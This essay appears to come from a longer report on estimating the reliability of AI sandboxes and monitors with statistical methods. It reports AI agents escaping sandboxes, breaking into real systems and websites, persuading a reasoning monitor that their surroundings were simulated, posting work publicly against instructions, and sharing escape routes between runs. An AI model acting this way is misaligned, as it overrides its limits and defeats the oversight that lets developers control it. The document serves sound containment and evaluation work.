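AI agents mostly don't qualify for this exception. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the runs in which Claude broke into real systems each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a shorter run would not be the same test. But AI developers can run far more copies than an aircraft manufacturer can. The 3 million clean runs needed for a bound of one in a million would take about 3,400 years at ten hours each, or four months with 10,000 agents working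 at once, which is expensive but conceivable. Keeping the software, configuration and model unchanged for that long may be harder. The test is also dangerous, because any breach is real unless the evaluators have put another barrier around the first.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, look back after two decades at the opposite conclusions engineers drew from the aviation arguments. Some respected practitioners think that assigning probabilities to design flaws wastes effort and invites self-deception. Others argued that because the billion-hour figure can't be proved, aircraft software can be certified on good practice alone. Littlewood and Strigini reject both. People who disagree about which practices make software safe are disagreeing about how often accidents will follow, and they can't settle that without some estimate of frequency.

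They also deny having set a numerical limit, although other writers often credit them with one of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 failures per demand. The reliability that testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence they require. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, supports this view, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Engineering standards have not settled the question either. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for validating the most critical software, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

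In the 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that another kind of evidence, such as a mathematical proof about the design, can support the claim that the software contains no relevant flaw at all, rather than a claim about how often a flaw would cause trouble. An evaluator would need this kind of evidence to support the "80% that there is no flaw" in the table of priors. It seems more promising for a small component, such as a filter that passes only one type of message, than for a package server. Even then, the evaluator would want to know how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, and Littlewood and Strigini found that nobody was collecting those figures.

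### Assumptions behind the bound

All of these calculations treat the runs as independent draws from the conditions that will apply later. Suppose an evaluator's 1,000 clean runs are 50 tasks repeated 20 times each. If the agent does much the same thing each time it repeats a task, the evaluator has closer to 50 results than 1,000, and the bound is about 6% instead of 0.3%. Even a thousand runs on easy tasks, where the agent never needs anything from outside the sandbox, give little reason to expect a clean run on a task that it cannot solve from inside.

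The conditions must also stay the same. After a software update or a change of model, the old record counts only to the extent that the new runs will resemble the old ones.

The rule of three also assumes that somebody would have noticed every breach, which is probably its least safe assumption for a sandbox. An agent can use an open internet connection for hours without affecting anything its evaluators monitor.

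Correcting for this is simple if the evaluator knows what share of breaches they would notice. Call that share s. A run then produces a noticed breach with probability ps, and the clean record only puts a limit on that product:

(1 − ps)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is at most about 3/(ns)

After 1,000 apparently clean runs, an evaluator who would notice every breach can put the upper bound on the breach rate at 0.3%. The bound rises to 0.6% if they would notice half of breaches, 3% if they would notice one in ten, and 30% if they would notice one in a hundred, at which point the record provides almost no assurance. The number of runs needed for a given bound grows by the same factor, so the 3 million clean runs in the earlier example become 30 million if the evaluators catch a tenth of breaches.

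An average value of s can also be misleading. Suppose a monitor catches every direct connection to the internet but none that goes through the package mirror. If nine tenths of past breaches were direct, the estimate of s would be 90%. But s is zero for breaches through the mirror, so no number of clean runs can put an upper bound on how often those breaches happen.

This problem has become more important as testing has become easier. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini observed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and that the main doubt was now whether the testing equipment and the method of judging each result could be trusted. For example, when Anthropic replayed its 2026 incidents through new monitors that read the model's written reasoning, the monitors missed Mythos 5's malicious package. The model had argued that its surroundings were simulated, and the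 monitor accepted the argument. The monitors did catch the other incidents, and a separate set that blocks actions as they happen caught this behavior reliably. Measuring s requires a test of the monitoring itself. Evaluators who have not measured it should at least calculate the bound for several plausible values.

### Six runs in 141,006

Claude broke into real systems in six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review, or about one in 23,500. People can easily mistake that rate for the chance that a sandbox fails, just as they can misread a record without failures.

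The 141,006 runs came from many different environments. In most, the barrier may have been sound and the chance of a break-in close to zero, but in a few the connection was open and the chance could have been large. If, hypothetically, the environments with open connections accounted for 1,000 runs, their break-in rate would be 6 in 1,000 and the rate elsewhere would be zero. The pooled rate would then describe neither group, and it would roughly predict the number of break-ins only if Anthropic repeated the same mixture of environments, models and mistakes.

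Anthropic's later experiments suggest that the rate of harmful actions can differ greatly between environments. Its researchers built a simulated, misconfigured hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Eighty percent is almost 19,000 times the pooled rate of 1 in 23,500. The comparison is rough, because the researchers designed the exercise to reproduce the conditions that had led to trouble, and Anthropic is unsure how well the results apply to real systems. Still, an evaluator who had planned for the pooled rate would have been badly unprepared for an environment like this one.

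The six runs were also not independent. Anthropic says that four of them were runs of the same evaluation and hit the same organization, because its name matched the fictional target's. All six depended on unintended internet access in one partner's environments. A standard 95% interval that treats them as independent would extend from about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000. That range is much too narrow, because a single correction to the network settings might have prevented every case, and a slightly different choice of tasks might have produced dozens.

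The count includes only the break-ins that the July review found. It leaves out the seventh run, which was found later, and any run in which Claude reached the open internet without breaking into anything. More recently, Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reported that the review of transcripts begun in July also found unintended actions on federal, state and local sites. Models that were meant to have web access apparently took at least some of those actions.

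Searching more widely does not necessarily raise the rate, because the denominator grows too. Anthropic's wider search found seven such runs in about 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. That rate is nearly 3,000 times lower than the July figure, although no barrier had become safer. Most of the added transcripts came from other kinds of work, including many evaluations unrelated to hacking.

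To estimate the chance that a model uses a connection left open by a failed sandbox, evaluators would need the number of runs in which the connection was open and the number of those in which the model used it. The first number, which is the denominator, would be much smaller than the total number of runs. Anthropic has not published either figure. Even together, they would not show how likely a connection is to be open. To estimate that, evaluators would have to count environments rather than runs and check the connections in each one.

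## How can a test tell a sound barrier from a leaky one?

An evaluator who checks the connections in an environment still has to decide how far to trust the check. For a sandbox, that depends mostly on the test's detection power, the chance that it would reveal an open path if there were one. Similarly, a negative result on a medical screening test is reassuring only if the test usually comes out positive in people who have the disease.

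Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a sandbox has an open path to the internet, and runs a test that never raises a false alarm. If the test has 60% power, meaning it catches 60% of leaky sandboxes, and this sandbox passes, the evaluator should lower that estimate to 4.3% by Bayes' rule. Out of 1,000 sandboxes like this one, 40 leaky ones and all 900 sound ones would pass. With 99% power, only one leaky sandbox would pass, and the estimate falls to 1 in 901, or 0.11%.

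| Detection power | Leaky sandboxes that pass, out of 100 | Credence in an open path after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10% |
| 20% | 80 | 8.2% |
| 60% | 40 | 4.3% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.11% |

The last row assumes that the evaluator knows the test's power. Suppose instead that they are 80% sure the power is 99%, but think there is a 20% chance that the test does nothing, perhaps because it runs on the wrong machine. A leaky sandbox would then pass about 21% of the time, and a pass would lower the credence that the sandbox leaks only to 2.3%, about twenty times the figure in the table. This evaluator would gain more from confirming that the test works than from making it more sensitive.

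False alarms barely change what a pass means. If the 60% test also raises an alarm on 5% of sound sandboxes, a pass leaves the credence in an open path at 4.5% instead of 4.3%. But an alarm now raises it only to 57%, so people who investigate alarms will often find nothing and may start to ignore them. Ignoring them would be a mistake, because an open path is still more likely than not.

### Severe tests

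Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, bases her account of evidence on a similar idea. In her view, a claim passes a severe test only if the result agrees with the claim and the test would very probably have shown the claim to be false if it were.

How severe a test is depends partly on which claim it is testing. Trying to open a few outside web pages from the agent's machine severely tests the claim that the machine has no working direct connection to the web, but barely tests whether the agent can reach the internet by some other route. Evaluators can easily run a severe test of a narrow claim and then report a broader one.

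Mayo does not use severity to update a prior credence, and she criticizes approaches that assign probabilities to hypotheses. But someone deciding whether to start a dangerous run probably can't avoid priors. If an evaluator had 90% credence that a sandbox was leaky, passing the 99% test would still leave about an 8% chance of a leak. The sandbox that started at 10% would have a 0.11% chance after passing the same severe test. A sensible compromise is to report the test's power against each kind of leak separately from the final credence, so that a reader with a different prior can redo the calculation.

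### Methods of testing a barrier

The easiest method is usually to read the configuration from the running machines and compare it with the design document. This could catch a connection left open by mistake, as in Irregular's environments. Software versions need the same check. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a flaw that OpenAI found in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's source code had contained a fix for the root cause since February, before anyone knew the flaw was a security problem, but no new version came out at the time. Anyone who checked only the latest source code would have missed the flaw in the installed copies.

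Spot checks can easily miss misconfigured machines. If 5 of 200 machines have the wrong setting, an evaluator who inspects 10 at random has only about a 23% chance of finding any of them. A script can check all 200, but only for mistakes its author thought of.

Evaluators can also list everything the agent must not reach, such as outside servers, the host and other agents' containers, and try to reach each one from inside the sandbox with the agent's own permissions. They should use an outside server that they own. They should also try any credentials the agent might find, since Claude Mythos 5 got online with credentials from inside its exercise. Finally, they should try a connection that is supposed to work, because a broken test program that can't connect to anything will make the barrier look sound.

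This method can catch almost every leak through a listed path while missing all the others. Suppose the evaluator's 10% credence in a leak consists of 6 percentage points for listed paths and 4 for unlisted ones. If the evaluator finds every listed connection closed, the 6 points disappear, leaving 4 out of 94, or 4.3%, the same result as the 60% test above. Repeating the attempts would not lower the figure further, but finding no leak with a different test that catches 60% of unlisted leaks would lower it to about 1.7%.

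Evaluators can test the monitoring by planting a known leak. They open a path to a server they control, have a harmless program use it at a time the monitoring staff don't know about, and record whether anyone reports it and how quickly. If the staff catch all 20 planted leaks, the 95% lower bound on their detection rate for leaks of that kind is about 86% (0.05 to the power of 1/20). Evaluators can then use this figure to adjust the bound from a clean record. They can also plant flaws to test a red team. A team that finds 15 of 20 planted flaws has a detection rate of roughly 75% for similar flaws.

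OpenAI's replay of the July attack through its new monitoring was similar, because the correct response was known in advance. But a planted leak on a live system can test more. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI's earlier monitoring did not cover every training and inference workload that used tools. A leak planted in an uncovered workload would have exposed this gap by going unreported. Business Today describes the new system as a chain: probes of the model's internal activity pass suspicious cases to reviewer models, then to investigative agents and finally to people. A planted leak can show where in this chain a warning gets lost. In June, people let the evaluation continue after the software had raised an alert.

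The main weakness of planted leaks is that they resemble only the leaks their designers can imagine. Staff may also behave differently if they know a drill is due that week. Evaluators have to remove every planted leak afterwards, because any they miss will leave a real hole in the barrier.

Independent testers can help find paths that the designers didn't imagine, and they may also be more persistent. OpenAI described in 2025 how outside testers found flaws in one of its products, first judged them unexploitable, and later discovered that they could be exploited. If the testers had stopped at their first judgment, they would have reported a much more reassuring result.

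In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the work, they can get access to source code, unfinished versions of models, monitoring systems and the engineers responsible. This access should make testers more likely to find a leak, because they won't have to spend weeks working out how the system works. It could also pass the designers' assumptions on to the testers, so a laboratory might want another team to start without it. Most of the announced work is about alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and monitoring. Apollo Research, for example, will assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that was covertly working against its developers. This is relevant to containment, but it doesn't test whether a sandbox can hold the model.

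All of these results become less informative after a change to the environment, including a software update, a new task, new login credentials or a new model. If each change has a 2% chance of opening a path, the chance that at least one of 30 changes has done so is about 45%. Evaluators can automate many of the checks and run them before every campaign. Campus Technology reported in August that OpenAI planned automated tests that would continuously probe the boundaries of its research environments.

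Repeating a fixed set of tests mostly catches old problems that return. OpenAI acknowledged in December that its fixed alignment tests cover only known risks in selected environments, and that models can learn to recognize the patterns in them. Containment tests probably have the same limits, so evaluators also need people or AI systems to keep looking for new flaws.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

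Software engineers have used capture-recapture, a method from ecology, to estimate how many flaws remain in a program after two teams have searched it. Ecologists use the method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later check how many fish in a new catch have marks.

Suppose one team finds 12 flaws in a barrier, another finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, so it seems to find about half of the flaws that exist. If its 10 flaws are half of the total, there are 20:

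estimated total = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

The teams have found 16 different flaws between them (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 remain. This estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small. If the teams had found two fewer flaws in common, the estimated total would have been 30. A rough 95% interval for the total runs from the 16 already found to about 25.

The method assumes that both teams search the same unchanging barrier, that they work independently, and that someone can tell when two reports describe the same flaw. It also assumes that no flaw is easier for both teams to find than the others. This last assumption is usually false, and the error makes the barrier look better than it is. For example, a barrier might have 10 easy flaws, which each team has an 80% chance of finding, and 30 hard ones, which each team has a 10% chance of finding. Each team would find 11 flaws on average,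 with 6 or 7 in common. The formula would give a total of about 18, when the true number is 40.

Teams that share training or tools tend to find the same flaws, which has a similar effect. Two teams of agents running on the same AI model are an extreme case, because both will miss any flaw that the model can't find. The estimate can also be too high if the teams divide the work between them, since they will then find few of the same flaws.

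Another approach estimates the chance that the next attempt will reveal something new. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it from their codebreaking work in the Second World War. If many of the kinds of thing observed so far have appeared only once, there are probably more kinds still to come. The simplest Good-Turing estimate is:

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

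For example, if a red team makes 2,000 attempts on a barrier and 14 kinds of behavior each turn up exactly once, the chance that the next attempt will produce a new kind is about 14/2,000, or 0.7%.

Marcel Böhme and colleagues apply this idea to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. They treat each input as an animal caught in a survey and each behavior of the program, such as running a particular piece of code, as a species. This is useful even if the fuzzing has found no flaws, because new behaviors are much more common than new flaws. If a flaw would always show up as a new behavior, the chance that the next input exposes a flaw is at most the chance that it produces a new behavior.

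The estimate assumes that each attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution. Many modern fuzzers violate this assumption by building on inputs that have already produced something new. Böhme and colleagues found that estimators designed for simpler fuzzers can seriously understate the risk in such cases. The same problem arises when a red team learns from its discoveries.

Good-Turing estimates also depend on what counts as a kind of behavior. If the categories are very broad, none will appear only once, and the estimate will be zero. It will also be zero if 2,000 attempts all do the same thing. Even a sound estimate applies only to attempts like those in the test, and 0.7% per attempt is not a small risk over thousands of runs. Neither method measures how serious the remaining flaws are, so four unfound flaws could all be harmless, or one could let an agent out.

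### OpenAI's red-teaming of its rebuilt environment

In August 2026 OpenAI said it had hardened and red-teamed its research environments after the attack on Hugging Face. In September a model got online anyway, through a misconfiguration. Either the red team missed the mistake, which would call for stronger testing, or someone introduced it later, which would call for more frequent testing.

OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models and rebuilt the environment without live internet access. Agents can instead browse an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. To test the new barriers, OpenAI had teams of AI agents, running on its strongest models, try to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (23 October) calls this "high-compute" red-teaming. *Managing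 frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, lists the agents' goals as reaching the live internet, escaping security boundaries and communicating with agents they are meant to be isolated from.

The red-team agents achieved all three. They escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated, in one case through the side effects of sharing a processor. The Straits Times reports that some of the flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI fixed the flaws and, according to Engadget, disclosed those in several virtual machines and added monitoring checks for models that try to collaborate. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and plans to keep it offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported several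 new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By November the red-teaming was continuous, and the sandboxes it tested were one of several layers of protection.

Using its strongest models was a good choice, since a barrier tested only by weak attackers could easily fail against a strong one. The discoveries also showed that the red team could find real flaws, which three failed connection attempts in July could not show. But evaluators can't convert a large amount of computing directly into a percentage confidence in the barrier. The models in a long training run may make far more attempts than the red team did, and the next model may find flaws that all of today's models miss. In its December discussion of alignment testing, OpenAI cautioned that the results of adversarial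 audits depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often problems occur in real use.

### What a fix should do to confidence

Finding and fixing a flaw makes a barrier safer, as long as the repair works and adds no new flaw. But the discovery is also evidence that the barrier's builders made mistakes, and they may have made others. Whether an evaluator should be more or less confident than before the test depends on which effect is larger.

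In a simple model, an evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that a barrier is well built and a 20% chance that it is badly built. Well-built barriers have an average of 0.5 serious flaws and badly built ones have an average of five, with the number of flaws following a Poisson distribution in each case. A red team has a 60% chance of finding each flaw, and engineers perfectly repair every flaw it finds. Before the test, the evaluator is 51% confident that the barrier has at least one serious flaw.

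| Flaws found and fixed | Credence that the barrier was badly built | Credence that a serious flaw remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 19% |
| 1 | 14% | 28% |
| 2 | 63% | 61% |
| 3 | 94% | 83% |

After one repair, the evaluator should be more confident in the barrier than before the test, but less than if the red team had found nothing. After two repairs, the evaluator should be less confident than before the test, even though the barrier has two fewer flaws. If each repair also has a 10% chance of introducing a new flaw, the probability that the barrier has a flaw after one repair rises from 28% to 35%.

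The exact numbers depend on the evaluator's priors. An evaluator who was already certain that a barrier was badly built would learn nothing about its quality from more flaws, and each repair would improve it. In practice, it helps to track how often new flaws are found. If equally strong teams keep searching and rarely find new flaws, the remaining ones are probably few or hard to find. If they keep finding flaws at the same rate, the repairs have not made much difference yet.

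Confidence should also depend on the type of repair. In July OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about in its package service, and agents got out through another within two days. Cutting the whole training cluster off from the internet is a better kind of fix because it can stop agents from using package-service flaws that nobody has found. The red team still found ways around the new design, so it would be wrong to treat the connection as physically absent. It seems reasonable to have more confidence in OpenAI's environment after the autumn repairs than in August. Most of the increase should come from the new design and the continued search for flaws, since fixing every known flaw was also the plan in July.

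Evaluators can check a test by using the old version of a repaired barrier. They run the test on an isolated copy that still has the flaw, and then on the repaired version. If both versions pass, the test can't detect the flaw, so its result is no evidence that the repair worked. If only the repaired version passes, the repair has probably blocked the attack used in the test. The evaluators should then try variations on that attack, rerun the other tests in case the repair broke something else, and give the red team time to look for a new way out.

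## How does the estimate change when the contained system searches for a way out?

Unlike a red team, the agent inside the sandbox may look for flaws without being asked to, and over many more runs. If it does, a count of clean runs means something different. Ordinary reliability statistics describe accidental failures. A program receives inputs in proportions that stay much the same from week to week, which engineers call its operational profile, and occasionally it handles one wrongly. The failure probability in the rule of three is the share of inputs that the program handles wrongly.

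Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, asked whether these statistics could also describe attacks on a computer. They concluded that security never has a fixed operational profile, because attackers drop methods that no longer look promising and invent new ones. Attackers who try their best ideas first should succeed less often per hour over time, while those who learn from their failures should succeed more often. Littlewood and colleagues thought these effects might cancel out, but said that only experiments could settle the question. Newer methods often still assume a fixed profile. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive a bound on the chance of a new kind of failure that holds no matter when testers stop, but the basic version of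 the bound requires independent draws from a fixed pattern of use.

### Whether a flaw exists and whether a run finds it

When the system searches for a way out, two numbers are more useful than a single failure rate. One is q, the credence that the barrier has a flaw the system could find. The other is d, the chance that any one run finds and uses the flaw if it exists.

chance of at least one breach in n runs = q × (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ)

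Suppose there is a 5% chance that the barrier has a flaw (q) and, if it does, a 0.1% chance that any given run finds it (d). Over 1,000 runs, the system has a 63% chance of finding a flaw that exists, so the overall chance of a breach is 3.2%. Now suppose all 1,000 runs are clean. Out of 1,000 barriers like this one, 950 would be sound and 50 flawed, and about 18 of the flawed ones would also pass the test. The chance that this barrier is flawed therefore falls only to 18 in 968, or 1.9%. The same system has a 1.2% chance of a breach in the next 1,000 runs. A system ten times better at finding flaws has a chance of about 1.9%, because it would almost certainly find the flaw if there is one.

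Using a single failure rate gives a much higher estimate over many runs. The average chance of a breach on the first run is 5% of 0.1%, or 1 in 20,000. If that rate were constant, a breach would be about 99% likely over 100,000 runs. In the two-part model, the chance never exceeds 5%, because there is a 95% chance that the barrier has no way out for the system to find. Littlewood and colleagues also noted that an attacker might fail even with unlimited resources.

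The value of a clean record depends heavily on d, which evaluators seldom know. In each row of this table, q starts at 5%.

| Chance per run of finding the flaw (d) | Breach in the first 1,000 runs | Credence in the flaw after 1,000 clean runs | Breach in the next 1,000, same system | Breach in the next 1,000, system ten times better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0% | 0.0002% | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |
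| 0.1% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.48% | 4.5% | 0.43% | 2.9% |
| 0.001% | 0.05% | 5.0% | 0.05% | 0.47% |

In the third row, the better system is almost seven times as likely to get out as the system that produced the record.

A better system may also find flaws that the old one could never have found, and the old record contains no evidence about those. Suppose the evaluator in the main example thinks there is a 3% chance that such a flaw exists, and that the new system would have a 1% chance per run of finding it. The chance of a breach in the next 1,000 runs is then about 4.8%, which is higher than the evaluator's estimate of 3.2% before any testing.

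### When runs share what they find

The estimates so far assume that each run has to find the flaw for itself. In the main example, if at least one of the 1,000 runs gets out, an average of 1.6 do. Now suppose the runs happen one after another, and the first agent to get out leaves a note that all later agents can use. The chance of any breach is still 3.2%, but if one happens, an average of about 580 runs get out. If the runs are simultaneous and long enough for every agent to read the note, all 1,000 could get out. Evaluators who estimate only the chance of a first breach would miss this difference.

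Sharing failures between runs also makes a breach more likely. Suppose a barrier has 1,000 possible ways out, at most one is open, and the chance that one is open is 5%. Each run has time to try one. If one is open, 1,000 runs that choose at random have a 63% chance of finding it. Runs that read each other's notes and skip what has already failed are certain to find it, which raises the overall chance of a breach from 3.2% to 5%. Littlewood and colleagues used a similar example, in which an attacker has eliminated most of the possible passwords and could sell that knowledge to someone else.

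A clean record from cooperating agents is stronger evidence for the same reason. After 1,000 such runs without a breach, none of the 1,000 ways out can be open. It is dangerous to test agents that work alone and then run agents that can communicate, as OpenAI's agents did through their message board in July.

Discoveries can also spread through training or publication. If a way out helps an agent score well during training, the finished model may use it in every later run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that got around its sandbox and posted a result, a faster way to train a small language model, on GitHub, despite instructions to report only on OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people and Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model, had already used the method in their own work. The method did no harm, but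 a sandbox flaw could have spread in the same way.

### Tests that are easier than real use

That model needed an hour to find a flaw in its sandbox. Earlier models had given up on posting the result when they met the restriction, and OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed the new model's persistence. Suppose evaluators had checked the sandbox with 6,000 ten-minute runs, or 1,000 hours of activity. The rule of three would give a reassuring bound of 0.05% per run. But if finding the flaw takes an hour of continuous work, d is zero in every run, and the evaluators would have learned nothing about the flaw.

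Long runs can also change how a model behaves. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions late in a long run, and that each step in a series could look acceptable even when the series led to something nobody would have approved. It paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring that follows a whole run. It now recommends that tests match the mix and length of real runs.

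On 20 July, OpenAI reported several weeks without any serious circumvention of its safeguards after it restored limited access. The same day, its responders connected its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The two are consistent because the report covered monitored internal use, while the break-in came from an evaluation. But anyone who had relied on the internal record to judge the risk in that evaluation would have been badly wrong.

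Evaluators can also give the system too little computing, which they usually measure in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that each tenfold increase in the token budget raised success by roughly the same amount. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found a similar effect on several of seven benchmarks in fields including mathematics and cybersecurity. Most of their budgets were ten to a thousand times larger than usual. Newer models usually did better at large budgets, so a small fixed budget may underestimate each generation by more than the last. If success is still rising at the largest budget tested, evaluators have not found the model's limit.

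More computing does not always help, though. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens in about 81% of the hacking exercises it failed, yet a much larger budget hardly improved its success rate. Evaluators should probably measure how success changes with budget for their own system and barrier, because a general trend might not apply.

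The choice of tasks is easier to overlook. Evaluators like to rehearse with tasks they know the model can solve, because a failure then suggests a fault in the setup. But an agent that can solve its task has little reason to look for a way out of the sandbox. If OpenAI had rehearsed its July evaluation without the 198 tasks that no model had solved, the rehearsal might well have shown no escapes.

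Evaluators may also have to rehearse with an older model because the new one isn't ready. Together, such differences can have a large effect. If short runs, small budgets and easy tasks each cut d to a third, d is 27 times lower in the test than in real use. With a real d of 0.1%, 1,000 clean test runs would then lower q only from 5% to 4.8%.

### Forecasting rare behavior from near misses

Even a realistic test is usually much smaller than the deployment that follows it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast failures in a large deployment from a small sample that may contain none. A prompt that nearly always gets a harmless answer might get a harmful one once in a million attempts. They call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability, and it shows how close each prompt came to causing a failure.

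The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs such as the worst flood in a century. According to this theory, the highest values in many kinds of data follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for a rescaled version of the elicitation probability p:

score = −log(−log p)

Under this assumption, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls almost linearly as the score rises, at least among the highest scores. The forecaster fits a line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extends it to rarer prompts.

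For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, each further tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent by a third of its current value. The worst prompt in 10,000 should have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

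Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They also used multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, resist shutdown or move its own data elsewhere. When they used a sample of 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample and deployment sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve.

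These tests were favorable to the method in some ways. The deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the samples and drew prompts from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. To save computing, most of the misuse experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence rather than the chance of any harmful answer.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, offer a way around that last limit, called importance sampling. They alter a model to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from only 500 samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the estimate can be badly wrong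 if the altered model rarely produces some of the failures that the original would. Angell and colleagues studied only single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering, a very different setting from an agent working for hours. They also found that rewording a request without changing its meaning could change the risk by several orders of magnitude.

In a harder test, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the forecast to real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic. The forecast underestimated the highest risk for all eleven language models tested. One explanation is that a small sample can lack a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that a large deployment will include. The forecast is then based only on the common kinds, and if those carry little information about the rare kind, no other method could do better from the same sample.

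For containment, the method seems best suited to forecasting how often an agent will start looking for a way out. Evaluators could estimate the chance of a search on each task in a sample and extrapolate to a larger set of tasks. Forecasting d would be harder, because an agent close to discovering a flaw may look no different from one that is far from it. Evaluators can't determine q from a sample of the agent's behavior, because q also depends on the barrier.

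### When evidence should expire

A clean record can remain useful as it ages. If nobody has changed the barrier, a flaw that 1,000 runs ruled out in March is still absent in September. But evaluators may be using a better system by then, and systems can improve quickly. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), a model announced in April 2026 succeeded at least once on every task, including the hardest ones, which the best models had failed only months earlier.

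Recalculating the risk is a sensible way to set the expiry. Suppose the evaluators in the main example will accept at most a 1.5% chance of a breach in their next 1,000 runs. With the same system the chance is 1.2%, so they can go ahead. The chance passes 1.5% once the system is about 1.6 times as good at finding the flaw, and they then need new evidence. They can estimate the improvement by giving the old and new models isolated copies of the barrier with the same planted flaws, though the estimate will be rough unless both models find quite a few of the flaws.

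Longer runs, larger budgets, new tools and a new channel between agents can all raise d, just as a better model can. Public disclosure of a flaw in the sandbox software may suddenly raise d almost to 1, even if the model and the barrier stay the same. Evaluators won't notice every such change, so they have good reason to set a latest date as well.

Evidence that a barrier fails usually stays valid longer than evidence that it works. If a weak model got out, evaluators should assume that a stronger one can too until someone has fixed the flaw and tested the fix.

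### Effort and price as measures

Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring a system's security by the effort an attacker spends before a breach, rather than by the time that passes, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. This suits AI testing fairly well, since the laboratory pays for the agent's computing and knows how much it has used. An evaluator could report that a red team spent $200,000 of computing on the barrier without a breach, and that the planned campaign will use $50,000.

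But effort is hard to reduce to one number. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* includes in it an attacker's education, skill, experience and resources, as well as computer time and working hours. The same $50,000 buys much more searching from a skilled model than from an unskilled one. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), the best-scoring model on a test of defensive security work used about a tenth as many tokens as some other models.

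Schechter suggested using a price instead in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002). He defined a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a vulnerability in it. A developer can estimate this by offering a standing reward for every new vulnerability and repairing each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another for less than the reward would presumably have claimed it, so the cost to break should be at least as high as the reward. If somebody does collect the reward, its amount is an upper limit on the cost to break until the developer fixes the flaw.

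The argument holds only if the people who could find a flaw know about the reward and want it. A laboratory's unreleased model may be better at finding flaws than anyone who saw the offer, and an agent trying to finish its task has no reason to compare the reward with the value of escaping. Schechter also points out that an attacker can spread the cost of a discovery over many thefts. A barrier that costs $50,000 to break looks strong against a single run with $100 of computing, but weak against 10,000 such runs that share discoveries and cost $1 million in total.

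A price is useful for comparing two barriers, but someone deciding whether to start a campaign also needs to know the chance of a breach. The average cost of a breach doesn't give that chance, and it is infinite if the barrier might have no flaw. Evaluators could instead state how much searching would raise the chance of a breach to some limit, such as 1%. In the main example, before any testing, that takes about 223 runs, or $22,300 at $100 a run. With a system ten times better at finding the flaw, it takes about 22 runs, or $2,200.

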